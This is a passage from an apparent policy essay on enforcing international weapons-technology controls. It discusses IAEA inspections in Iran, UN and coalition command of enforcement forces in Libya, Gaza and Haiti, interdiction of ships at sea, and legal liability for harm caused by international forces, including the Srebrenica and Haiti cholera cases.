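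Iran also says that inspections are unsafe. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible". The four Western governments acknowledge that safety has affected inspections. But they say in Farrey (2026), *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, that the agency sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep its inspectors away and could send them at short notice.

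The two sides are partly talking about different dangers, since protective clothing can shield inspectors from uranium dust but not from an air raid. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the American president threatened further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran has also made access conditional on a permanent end to the war and on terms unrelated to safety, such as reparations. Even if its safety concerns were real, Iran could still have sent the agency a written account of its uranium, as its safeguards agreement requires after an incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material.

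Iran says the agreement lacks provisions for safeguards during a war. Grossi recognised the unusual circumstances and offered to consider Iran's concerns, but only within the existing agreement. Whoever drafts the next treaty should address Iran's point, even if it doesn't excuse Iran now. The treaty could name a neutral state to escort inspectors, require all sides to hold their fire during a visit, and set a deadline for the inspected state to provide a written inventory. If an attacker refused to hold its fire, the treaty organisation should say so publicly and not count the missed visit against the state under attack.

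### The charges against the IAEA

Iranian officials accuse the agency of helping to make the strikes possible. They say its May 2025 report was political, that Grossi passed sensitive information about Iran's sites to the United States and Israel, and that the agency then refused to condemn the attack. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, also accused Grossi of suppressing the fact that in 2015 the agency had closed its questions about Iran's past work.

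The charge against the report itself is unconvincing. Darya Dolzikova, writing for RUSI, notes that the agency had documented the same problems for years under several Directors General. She had earlier criticised Grossi for being too forward on some questions, so she is not simply his defender. The agency's report also contained the sentence most useful to Iran, that there was no credible indication of a current weapons programme. An agency that wanted to justify a war would probably have left it out. The 2015 settlement could not have answered the new questions raised by the uranium traces that inspectors found from 2019 onwards.

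No independent body has confirmed that Grossi leaked Iranian secrets. But after American intelligence used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, no inspected state will take a denial on trust. Information can also reach Iran's enemies without a leak from Grossi. The IAEA is allowed to share safeguards information with its Board, where the United States in practice always has a seat. Reporters obtained the agency's confidential report of 13 November on the day it went to member states. If Iran told the agency exactly where its uranium was, and the agency put this in a report, American planners could read it.

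A new inspection body could withhold the precise locations of material from any member that had attacked the inspected state or threatened to. Its inspectors would tell the Board whether all the material was accounted for, and a few cleared experts from uninvolved countries could check the details. The excluded members would object that they were voting on evidence they could not see. That is a real drawback, but without the restriction, inspectors would be asking a government at war to disclose locations that its enemy could use to choose targets.

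Najafi complains that the agency has responded to the attacks with "deadly silence". Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports him as saying that the Board and the General Conference passed nearly ten resolutions in 1981 after Israel destroyed a single reactor. The word "silence" is unfair to Grossi, who told the Board in September 2025 that he had reported the attacks in detail to it and to the Security Council. In June 2026 he said that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" and that the agency had no double standards. In Ukraine, too, he has avoided blaming Russia by name for endangering a nuclear power plant.

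Najafi has a stronger case against the Board, which cited Iran's violations in four resolutions but did not condemn anyone for bombing the sites. In 1981 the United States could join in condemning the attack because only its ally, Israel, had taken part. In 2025 the United States was one of the attackers, as well as a leading member of the Board and a permanent member of the Security Council, where it could have vetoed any resolution like Resolution 487. Whatever each government's reasons, countries that accept inspections can see that they will be formally judged for violating safeguards, but that a state that bombs their safeguarded sites may not be.

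Other governments will draw conclusions from seeing Israel, which is outside the NPT, and the United States, one of its recognised nuclear powers, attack Iran, a non-nuclear member whose plants were under inspection. Iran's opponents can answer that it had broken the rules, and that a more open country would have had less to fear. RUSI doubts that full openness would have prevented the attack. After the first strikes, Pezeshkian asked the French president what guarantee Iran had that its sites would not be bombed again if it cooperated. An inspection body cannot give that guarantee, but its members could at least promise not to attack sites that inspectors are monitoring, and agree in advance to lose their votes if they break that promise.

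### The Director General's candidacy

Grossi is also a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. The Security Council recommends one candidate to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can veto the recommendation. So the United States, which bombed Iran, and Russia and China, which oppose the Board's action against Iran, can each end his candidacy while he is reporting on Iran.

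Grossi's candidacy is a conflict of interest whatever his motives, though nothing in the record shows that it has changed his findings. Nor does it clearly favour one side. A candidate who needs the consent of all five powers has a reason to avoid offending any of them, which could discourage him both from naming the states that bombed a nuclear site and from pressing a case that Russia and China dislike. He has pressed the case against Iran, and he was already avoiding assigning blame in Ukraine before the contest began. But Iranians who hear him condemn attacks without naming the attackers cannot know whether he is being properly neutral or protecting his prospects.

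In the Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November 2026, seven members encouraged Grossi's candidacy and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged it, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The ballots are secret, so nobody outside can tell whether his work on Iran lost him votes. By 4 December the Council had not chosen anyone for the term that begins on 1 January. One of his rivals, Rebeca Grynspan, heads the UN's trade agency, a job that does not require her to judge whether the states voting on her have broken an arms control treaty.

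American pressure on José Bustani at the OPCW showed how governments can threaten an inspector's present job. The prospect of a better job can create a similar dependence, which fixed terms and dismissal hearings do not prevent. The founding treaty of a new inspection body could bar its head from seeking any post that member governments control, both while in office and for two years afterwards. This might put off some ambitious candidates. A milder rule would let the head seek such a post but require them to hand all reports on disputed cases to a deputy from the day the candidacy was announced. The deputy would have to be someone who was not hoping for promotion from the same governments.

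## Raising, commanding and limiting the force

Israel and the United States could bomb Iran because they already had the aircraft, the crews and a chain of command. An international enforcement force has to assemble these first. The UN could keep its own standing force, or governments could pledge troops in advance. Governments could also lend contingents to the UN for a single mission, or form a coalition that fights under its own commanders with the Security Council's permission. In practice, governments have relied almost entirely on lent contingents and coalitions.

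### The army in the UN Charter

The founders of the UN meant the Security Council to have troops available to it. Article 43 of the Charter commits every member to provide armed forces, assistance and rights of passage under special agreements, which would set the number and type of troops, their readiness and their general location. Article 44 lets a country outside the Council take part in decisions about using its own contingent. Article 45 calls for members to keep air force units ready for urgent action. Under Articles 46 and 47, a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, helps the Council plan and gives the forces strategic direction. The drafters left it to be decided later who would command the forces.

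In April 1947 the committee reported that it agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles. The United States wanted a force of about 20 army divisions and the Soviet Union about 12. The Soviet Union also wanted the five powers to contribute identical forces, so that none could dominate. The others wanted each power to contribute what it had most of. The powers also disagreed about where the troops would be based and how soon they would have to go home. The talks had collapsed by 1948. The committee still meets but has almost nothing to do, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

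The Cold War explains why the agreements failed in 1948, but governments have not negotiated them since it ended either, though Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali asked them to in 1992. An agreement would commit a country's soldiers to wars that nobody can yet describe. Under a 1945 American law, Congress would have to approve the agreement, but the president could then send the pledged troops when the Security Council called for them, without asking Congress again. Few legislatures would willingly decide on all future wars in a single vote.

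Looser pledges have a different weakness because a government gives up nothing by making them and can later decline to honour them. By May 1994, 19 governments had told the UN that they had troops on standby. When the Council voted that month to reinforce its mission in Rwanda, during the genocide, none of them agreed to contribute. A technology treaty could make any state that broke its pledge pay the full cost of a replacement, though the replacement might still arrive too late.

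### A force that no state could challenge

In September 1961 President Kennedy presented the UN General Assembly with *Freedom from War*, a State Department plan to abolish national armies in three stages. An International Disarmament Organization would verify each stage. States would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and supply agreed numbers of people to a permanent UN Peace Force. By the end, "no state would have the military power to challenge" that force.

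Under the plan, the UN could have punished even a great power without starting a world war, which would have solved the problem that defeated Baruch in 1946. The objection is that nothing could then stop the Peace Force if its commanders disobeyed orders or one group of states gained control of the body that directed it. The Soviet Union's draft treaty of 1962 addressed this by putting Western, communist and neutral officers in joint command and requiring them to agree on everything. This requirement would have prevented misuse, but it would probably also have blocked most legitimate uses of the force.

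Making the force weaker doesn't solve the problem either, because any group of states strong enough to stop a rogue force could also stop a lawful one. Suppose that five powers each keep 10 units of military strength and the UN has 15. The UN force can defeat any one of them, and any two together can defeat it, but those two could also be violators defying it. With 60 units the UN could defeat all five together, and no combination of them could restrain it.

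The check therefore has to come from how the force works rather than from a rival army. Governments can withhold money, fuel or transport, and can call their own soldiers home. They could not call home the members of a standing volunteer force. Brian Urquhart, a former senior UN official, proposed such a force in 1993, with about 5,000 members. It would have been too small to threaten most governments. It could have guarded a sealed laboratory until larger forces arrived, but it could not have fought its way into a country with a strong army.

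### UN command and coalition command

| | UN command | Coalition under a Council resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives orders | The Secretary-General, through a head of mission and a force commander | A lead state or alliance |
| National vetoes | Governments keep discipline and may withdraw troops; some also overrule orders | Governments agree limits with the lead state and may withdraw |
| Rules of engagement | Written by the UN Secretariat | Written by the coalition |
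| Reporting | The Secretary-General reports to the Council | The coalition reports on itself |
| Funding | Compulsory dues from all UN members | Participants and donors |
| Expiry | Usually six or twelve months, renewable | Varies; some mandates have no end date |

Rules of engagement set out when soldiers may shoot, detain people or enter buildings. A contingent's own government may give it narrower rules, and its commander will usually obey that government first. In Mogadishu in 1993, the UN asked Italy to replace General Bruno Loi, who had been checking UN orders with Rome, but Italy refused.

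The risk of such refusals grows with the number of contingents an operation needs. If a raid needs five contingents and each has a 90% chance of accepting the order, all five will accept only 59% of the time. With a sixth contingent in reserve, able to replace any of the others, the chance of having five rises to 89%. These figures assume that governments decide independently, but in a crisis they tend to watch one another. Still, a planner should have at least two countries able to do each essential job, and should get their national limits in writing before the force leaves.

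Forces under UN command can take offensive action. In 2013 the Council added an intervention brigade of about 3,000 troops to its mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with orders to "neutralize" armed groups. The soldiers came from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, whose governments were willing to fight, and within months they had helped the Congolese army defeat the M23 rebel movement. But M23 captured the city of Goma in January 2025, while UN troops were still in the country.

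A coalition usually acts faster because one state supplies most of the equipment and intelligence and gives most of the orders. But the Security Council can lose control of the force completely. In 1950 the Council asked the United States to name a commander for the force defending South Korea. That force, the United Nations Command, still exists, and in 1994 UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali confirmed that the Council did not control it.

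### Libya and the stretched mandate

In March 2011 the army of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, and he had threatened to show its defenders no mercy. Resolution 1973 authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack. It also banned flights over Libya and ruled out a foreign occupation force, but it set no end date. Ten Security Council members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. France, Britain and the United States began bombing two days later, and NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month.

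The bombing stopped the advance on Benghazi almost at once, but NATO then attacked command centres and troops across the country. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations as long as he held power. France later airdropped weapons to the rebels. In October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing, and rebels captured and killed him.

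South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, joined Russia, China, India and Brazil in complaining that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one to overthrow a government. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, NATO's secretary general, replied that the alliance had kept to the mandate. He said that it attacked military targets, not individuals, and that Gaddafi's forces were still shelling towns on orders from the command centres NATO was bombing.

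The wording partly supports NATO's reply, since protecting people from an army may require attacking that army wherever it is. The reply is less convincing on when the bombing should have stopped. In April Gaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, but the rebels rejected it because it left him in power, and the bombing continued. He might well have broken a ceasefire, but a mandate limited to protecting civilians should have required a serious attempt to find out. In 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Commons concluded that the intervention had drifted into regime change.

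Governments that objected could not stop the operation, because ending the authorisation needed a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. The Council ended the authorisation on 31 October 2011, after Gaddafi's death. The dispute also made the next mandate harder to get. When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that month, Russia's ambassador cited Libya.

Brazil responded in November 2011 with a paper on "responsibility while protecting". It proposed that states exhaust peaceful means first, that force stay within the letter and spirit of its mandate and do as little damage as possible, and that the Council monitor how states interpreted its resolutions. Western governments feared that people would die while diplomats exhausted every peaceful means. Brazil later said it did not mean a rigid sequence, but the Council never adopted the proposal. The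 monitoring was the better part of the proposal and would not have delayed intervention.

A mandate to enforce limits on a technology is easier to write than one to protect civilians. A mandate to destroy the centrifuges in a specific building leaves little to interpret, but if the mandate is to end the programme, a coalition could argue, as in Libya, that the programme will never end while the government survives. The mandate should therefore list the objects and places that may be attacked, and attacking anything else should require a new vote.

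### Gaza: disarmament under the Board of Peace

The newer mandate for Gaza has an expiry date, which Libya's lacked, but is vaguer about command. Middle East Eye's *Full text of the US resolution for Gaza* reproduces Resolution 2803, which the Council adopted in November 2025, a few weeks after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza. The resolution authorises an International Stabilization Force to ensure "the process of demilitarizing the Gaza Strip", which includes destroying military infrastructure, preventing it from being rebuilt, and permanently removing armed groups' weapons. The force must also protect civilians, help secure the borders and train a Palestinian police force.

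The force takes strategic guidance from the Board of Peace, a new international organisation, and must have a commander acceptable to the Board. Under the Board's charter, published in *Full text* (Magid, 2026), Donald Trump is chairman and the Board's majority decisions need his approval. He chooses which states to invite, selects and can dismiss the Executive Board, and has the final word on what the charter means. He stops being chairman only if he resigns or the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapacitated. *Establishing the Board of Peace* (Just Security, 2026) points out that the charter names him personally, so he could remain chairman after his presidency ends.

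In Grant and Keohane's terms, this is delegation, but hardly anyone can impose a sanction. Member states can leave or stop paying, and two thirds of them can block the chairman from expelling a member, but the charter gives them no way to dismiss him. The Council receives a report on the Board's work every six months, but the Board writes it. The Council could withdraw the mandate early only if the United States did not veto the decision.

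Several others can end the mission or prevent it from starting. The charter lets the chairman dissolve the Board whenever he thinks it appropriate. The Board also dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless he renews it, so it could expire on 31 December 2027, the day the Council's authorisation runs out. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* reported that Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's representative for Gaza, threatened in November 2026 to hand back the mandate if Israel broke its ceasefire commitments. Israel holds about two thirds of Gaza and can keep the force out. Its cabinet reportedly approved a small deployment in July, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended it until late November.

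More than a year after the vote, the force still had no contingent in Gaza. Its American commander, Major-General Jasper Jeffers, said on 3 December 2026 that up to 500 troops would enter Rafah, in the Israeli-held south, within 60 days (The Straits Times, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*). No American troops will go. The long-term plan is for 20,000 soldiers. Indonesia promised in February to send at least 8,000 and accepted the deputy command (Center for Israel Education, 2026), but put its deployment on hold in March. Morocco, Kosovo and Albania have signed agreements to take part.

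The governments involved disagree on what the troops are for. Israel says their only mission is to disarm Hamas. The Straits Times' *US aims for international Gaza force deployment in early 2026* (2025) reports that American officials had said the troops would not fight Hamas. The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said that the mandate allowed force but that its use would be "a conversation with each country". Kobi Michael, an Israeli researcher quoted by Arab News, sees no country willing to fight Hamas to disarm it. If every contributor refuses to fight, the mandate's phrase "all necessary measures" has no practical effect, and the force can collect only the weapons that Hamas chooses to hand over.

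Hamas has accepted a plan to give up its weapons in stages as Israeli troops withdraw, but Israel rejects it and wants disarmament first. Jeffers, the ISF chief, promised that his troops would not hinder Israel's response to imminent threats, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. The promise is sensible if he wants to avoid a clash with the Israeli army, but Palestinians will find it hard to see the force as neutral.

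China and Russia abstained. China called the resolution vague about the structure and composition of both the Board and the force, and Russia warned that enforcement could make the force a party to the conflict. The American representative replied that a vote against the resolution was "a vote to return to war", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). Panama's representative said that the perfect was the enemy of the good, and Algeria's supported the force as a route to full Israeli withdrawal. Their case for speed was reasonable while the ceasefire was fragile. A year later, the troops had not arrived, partly because of the questions the Council had skipped in order to act quickly.

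*The Charter of the Board of Peace* (Moitra, 2026) makes a different criticism, that the charter gives the Board a far broader scope than the Council did. The Council authorised the Board only for Gaza, and the charter never mentions Gaza. The Board cannot send troops to another country without that country's consent or a new Council decision. But a body created for one task can easily give itself a wider one, so a designer should require the Council's approval for any change to the body's founding text.

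### Haiti: two forces in one country

Haiti's government asked for foreign help against gangs that control most of the capital. A Kenyan-led mission, authorised in 2023, reached only about 1,000 of its planned 2,500 personnel, according to AP's *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026). In September 2025 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2793* (2025) replaced that mission with the Gang Suppression Force, which may attack gangs without the Haitian police and, in exceptional cases, detain people.

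The Bahamas, Canada, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Kenya and the United States direct the force through a Standing Group of Partners. They choose the force's commander and a special representative, who is not a UN official. The representative writes the rules of engagement after consulting the commander and Haiti. This arrangement spreads power more widely than the Board of Peace does, but the Council has no vote on the appointments or the rules.

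| | Gaza force | Haiti force |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Board of Peace | Seven governments |
| Who pays the troops | Voluntary donors | Voluntary donors |
| Who pays for supplies | Voluntary donors | UN members, through a UN Support Office |
| Council authority ends | 31 December 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Planned strength | 20,000 | 5,500, plus 50 civilians |
| Strength in late 2026 | No contingent in Gaza yet | 2,181 |

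The Support Office is meant to prevent the shortages that severely limited the Kenyan mission. The mission needed an estimated $800 million a year, but its trust fund had received only $113 million by late 2025, according to Isaac and Morland's *Kenyan police arrive in Haiti in first deployment since UN expands mandate*. The United States had given the fund $15 million, though it said it had spent more than $1 billion supporting the mission directly. Paying for food, fuel and aircraft from UN dues makes a force less dependent on any one donor, but the soldiers' pay still depends on donations.

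The Council renewed the mandate in September 2026, for six months instead of twelve (Xinhua, *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force*, 2026). As in the previous year, the vote was 12 to none, with China, Russia and Pakistan abstaining. China or Russia could have ended the mission with a veto. A short mandate gives critics a regular chance to demand answers, but troops who may have to leave in six months cannot plan much, and gangs can try to outlast them.

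Those critics had asked in 2025 about the chain of command, the rules of engagement, the cost and who would answer for abuses. Security Council Report's *Haiti* (2025) says that several questions were still unanswered on the day of the vote. European and other members obtained references to human rights law, but the United States kept adding "as applicable" to them. African members and Guyana wanted the authority to use force to depend on continuing consultation with Haiti's government. The United States refused, partly because Haiti already supported the text. Haiti had consented to the mission, but the resolution gave it no clear power to stop an operation it disliked.

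By September 2026 the United States could say that the force was starting to work, because it had opened roads and entered districts that the police could not. In November the force had 2,181 police and soldiers from seven countries, according to Infobae's *El Salvador refuerza su presencia en la ofensiva contra las bandas* (2026), and raided gang positions in the capital and the north. It reported killing at least six suspected gang members in one clash and setting fire to a dead gang leader's house. The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) cautions that nearly all such results come from the forces' own accounts. The resolution asks participating states to investigate abuses and report them publicly, so they are responsible for checking their own conduct. The UN estimates that 30 to 50 percent of gang members are children, which makes an independent count of the dead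 more urgent.

On 18 October, four Salvadoran soldiers in the UN-backed Gang Suppression Force disappeared after gunmen ambushed them. Later that month El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, sent more than 2,000 troops to Haiti with the Trump administration's support. The UN confirmed that these troops were not part of the Gang Suppression Force, and it was unclear who commanded them or how long they would stay, according to Infobae's *¿Puede Nayib Bukele ser el salvador de Haití?* (2026). Bukele's supporters can point out that he sent in days roughly as many troops as the authorised force had gathered in a year.

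El Salvador helps direct the authorised force but also has separate troops in Haiti, who are not bound by the Council's rules on detention, children and reporting. A Haitian whose house is burned down may not know which force did it. The Council could have prevented this by allowing a country into the Standing Group only if it kept all its troops in Haiti under the common command. A force that enforces technology controls should have the same condition, because a government impatient with the force's limits will otherwise be tempted to work around them.

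### Boarding ships that carry weapons goods

Navies come closest to enforcing technology controls by force when they board ships. In December 2002 Spanish marines stopped the *So San*, a freighter flying no flag, and found North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Any navy may board a ship without a nationality, but no law barred Yemen from buying the missiles, and the United States let them go. The following May, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to help one another intercept nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods. More than a hundred governments have endorsed it. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or troops of its own, and it creates no new right to board ships.

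On the high seas, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. Foreign navies may board without that state's consent in a few cases, such as piracy and slave trading, but not because a ship is carrying weapons parts. The United States has therefore signed boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under its agreement, Liberia is considered to have consented if it does not answer an American boarding request within two hours.

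The initiative achieved its best-known success without force. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to send the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya's secret enrichment programme. Libya gave up the programme that December, but it was already in talks with Britain and the United States, so the seizure probably hastened the decision rather than caused it.

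The Security Council has been cautious about going further, even against North Korea. Resolution 1874 of 2009 called on states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent. In 2017 an American draft would have let navies use all necessary measures against listed ships, but the final text, Resolution 2375, still required consent. A flag state that refuses consent must send the ship to a suitable port for inspection, and if it doesn't, the sanctions committee can consider blacklisting the ship. A later resolution that year required states to seize ships in their own ports if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

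These rules put pressure on countries that rent out their flags and care about their reputation. They have little effect on North Korea's own ships, because North Korea will not consent. Smugglers also moved coal and oil from ship to ship at sea to avoid ports where officials could seize the cargo.

The Council gave navies more authority to enforce the arms embargo on Libya. Resolution 2292 of 2016 let them board ships without the flag state's consent if they had first made good-faith efforts to obtain it. In November 2020, German soldiers on a European Union operation boarded a Turkish freighter, the *Roseline A*, after Turkey had not replied in time to a request for consent. Turkey then objected, and the soldiers left without finishing the search. They had a legal basis for staying, but their governments did not want to confront an ally.

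A technology treaty could apply Liberia's two-hour rule to buildings, so that a government could not block an inspection by failing to answer. The rule would not overcome an outright refusal. For that, the treaty would need consent that a member could not withdraw during a crisis. Force is much easier to limit at sea. A ship has a small crew and few bystanders, and a navy can send it to a port without destroying anything, whereas a laboratory may be in a city and have an army defending it. If a forbidden programme depends on imported parts, a force should try to stop them on the way before considering a raid on the laboratory.

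## Answering for harm done by the force

Suppose an international force blows up a warehouse that it believes holds forbidden equipment, but the building contains only furniture, and a night watchman loses his leg in the explosion. Almost everyone would agree that somebody owes him compensation. To get it, he has to show which party the explosion is legally attributable to, and then find a court or claims office that can make that party pay. Very few people harmed by international forces have managed to do both.

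### Whose act was it?

Rules of attribution determine whether a soldier's act legally counts as the act of an organisation, of his state, or of both. The most widely used are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 7, when a state lends troops to an organisation, their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over it. This means control of the particular act, so the watchman would need to know who ordered the explosion, and the papers showing that are probably secret. Under Article 8, an organisation answers for its agents' official acts even if they exceeded their authority or ignored instructions, so he would not have to argue about whether the soldiers disobeyed orders.

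Attribution can end a case before anyone looks at the facts. In March 2000, two brothers in a field near Mitrovica, Kosovo, were playing with unexploded bomblets from NATO's 1999 air campaign. A bomblet exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother Bekir. French troops led the sector as part of KFOR, a NATO-led force authorised by the Security Council. The boys' father complained that the troops had not cleared or marked the field. A French claims office replied that mine clearance was the UN's job.

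In *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Behrami's claim together with that of a man whom KFOR had detained for months without trial. The judges held that the UN's civilian mission was responsible for mine clearance, and that the detention was also the UN's act because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over KFOR. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court could not hear either claim. Later that year, the court applied the same reasoning to a landowner who said that Greek soldiers had occupied his land since 1999 without paying him.

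This reasoning is weak because NATO and national commanders, not the Council, chose whom KFOR arrested and which fields it used. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) give more weight to operational control than to ultimate control, which a body can hold without taking any part in the act.

The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *Case of Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011). British troops had held Hilal al-Jedda in Iraq for more than three years without charge. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *European Court of Human Rights Al Jedda vs United Kingdom*, Britain argued that its soldiers were exercising the authority of a multinational force under a Security Council resolution. The judges found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority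 over the detention, and that the soldiers' acts were still attributable to Britain even though the Council had authorised the force. They awarded him €25,000 plus costs.

The judges distinguished the two cases partly because the coalition was already in Iraq before the Council authorised it, whereas the Council had set up the Kosovo missions itself. Messineo (2012), in *Things could only get better*, finds this distinction problematic and asks whether the court had in fact overruled Behrami. British judges seem to think it had not. *What's Wrong with Behrami and Saramati* notes that they followed the older approach in two later cases, one nearly ten years after Behrami.

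The watchman's best hope is dual attribution, under which one act can be attributed to both the organisation and the state. He could then sue whichever one a court would hear a case against. Governments, not the UN, command the forces that the Council has authorised for Gaza and Haiti. Under the reasoning in Al-Jedda, a Haitian whose house the Gang Suppression Force burned down would have a claim against the country whose troops set the fire. He would probably have to bring it in that country's own courts, such as those of Kenya or El Salvador.

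### Immunity and the missing claims commission

If the explosion was the UN's act, the watchman cannot sue the UN unless it waives its immunity under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which covers every form of legal process. The drafters saw that this could leave injured people without a remedy, so Section 29 requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, which would normally include injury claims.

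The UN has only partly kept this promise. Since 1990, its model agreement with host countries has provided for a standing claims commission, with one member chosen by the UN, one by the host, and a chairman chosen jointly. The UN has never set one up. Instead, local boards of UN staff decide most claims, under rules the General Assembly adopted in 1998. The boards can pay at most $50,000 for a death or injury and nothing for emotional suffering, and claimants normally have six months to apply.

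The boards also pay nothing for damage due to "operational necessity", which roughly means damage from actions a commander honestly thought the mission required. That may be tolerable for a force that mostly harms people in road accidents. But an enforcement force would do most of its damage on purpose, in operations its commanders thought necessary, so the exception could exclude nearly every serious claim against it, including the watchman's.

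Criminal law also offers little to people harmed by the force. Under the UN's model status-of-forces agreement, only the sending state may prosecute its soldiers. In 2007 Sri Lanka recalled more than a hundred soldiers from Haiti after UN investigators found that members of the contingent had sexually exploited children, and none of them went to prison. The Secretary-General must waive a UN official's immunity when it would impede justice, but only if he thinks the waiver would not harm the UN. The 2025 resolution on Gaza lets the Board of Peace and participating states agree on immunities for the stabilisation force but creates no claims procedure for residents.

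### Srebrenica and the ten per cent chance

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a UN "safe area" that a Dutch battalion was supposed to protect, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2013 that this did not violate the relatives' right to a court.

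The claims against the Netherlands were more successful. In 2013 the Supreme Court held the state responsible for the deaths of three men whom the battalion had sent out of its compound. Amnesty International's *Netherlands* called this the first time a government had been "held to account" for its peacekeepers' conduct under a UN mandate. Relatives had earlier refused €20,000 each. They settled in 2015 and received a formal apology, according to DutchNews' *Dutch state agrees compensation deal with five Srebrenica relatives* (2015).

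A larger case, *Mothers of Srebrenica*, followed for the other victims. In its 2019 judgment, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands divided responsibility for the battalion's conduct at 11 p.m. on 11 July 1995. Until then the battalion had acted under UN command, and the relatives could not show that the Dutch government had directed any particular act. After the town fell, the government and the UN decided together to evacuate the refugees, and from that point the government also had effective control of the battalion. Nobody has had to answer in court for the failure to defend the town, because that was the UN's responsibility and the UN is immune.

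About 25,000 people had fled to the battalion. By the evening of 12 July, its officers knew that the Bosnian Serbs were separating out the men and might kill them. The court did not blame the battalion for helping with the evacuation outside the compound the next day, because the Bosnian Serbs would have taken the men there anyway and the soldiers kept women and children from being trampled. But about 350 men were inside the compound, where the Bosnian Serbs had not seen them, and the battalion did not give them the choice to stay, though it could have.

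The judges then estimated the chance that staying in the compound would have saved the 350 men hidden there. The appeal court had put it at 30%, mainly because the Bosnian Serbs had so far left the UN troops in the compound alone. The Supreme Court thought this showed little about how the Bosnian Serbs would react on finding the men. They would almost certainly have found them, and could then have cut off the compound's supplies or threatened to attack. The UN troops had received little air support before. But an open assault on them risked international outrage, and diplomatic or military pressure might have come in time. The Supreme Court put the chance at 10%, without giving a formula. Because the proceedings had already lasted twelve years, it settled the figure itself rather than send the case back.

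The families were therefore entitled to 10% of their damages, so a family with a loss of €100,000 could claim €10,000. If the court had required proof that staying would more likely than not have saved the men, the families would have received nothing. Kada Hotić, one of the bereaved, asked whether 10% was the value of a person. The figure represents the men's lost chance of survival rather than the value of their lives, but that distinction is hard to explain to a bereaved family.

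The Dutch government set up a claims commission to spare relatives what it called "protracted, complicated and emotionally taxing proceedings" (Detektor, 2020). The commission paid widows €15,000 and other close relatives €10,000. It received more than 8,000 applications concerning 2,690 victims and made 2,337 payments for 611 of them (Detektor, 2024). The commission never announced the total, but it was probably about €24 million, judging by the average of the first 1,145 awards.

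More than 25 years later, relatives had to prove, usually with eyewitnesses, that a man had been inside the compound. N1's *Compensation Commission for Srebrenica genocide victims concludes work with 2337 payouts* (2024) reports that some applicants died while looking for witnesses. Hotić received money for her husband but not for her son. A force enforcing technology controls could prevent much of this difficulty by recording everyone it detains, shelters or moves, and keeping a copy of the record outside the mission.

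The ruling also creates a bad incentive. The court held that a government has effective control only if it took part in an act or gave directions, not merely because it had the power to prevent the act. A cautious defence ministry might conclude that it is safest to leave every decision to the UN, even when it can see a disaster coming.

### Haiti's cholera

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, downstream of a camp of Nepalese peacekeepers whose sewage had reached a river. The disease killed 9,000 people and infected another 800,000, according to Prishtina Insight. In 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN for about 5,000 victims, asking for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. The UN replied in 2013 that it could not receive the claims because they would require a review of political and policy matters. The UN in effect ruled on its own case by deciding that claims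 over spilled sewage were not the kind of private dispute that Section 29 covers.

The victims sued in New York. A judge dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016. It held that the UN keeps its immunity even if it has failed to provide another way of settling claims. On that reading, claimants cannot enforce the UN's duty under Section 29.

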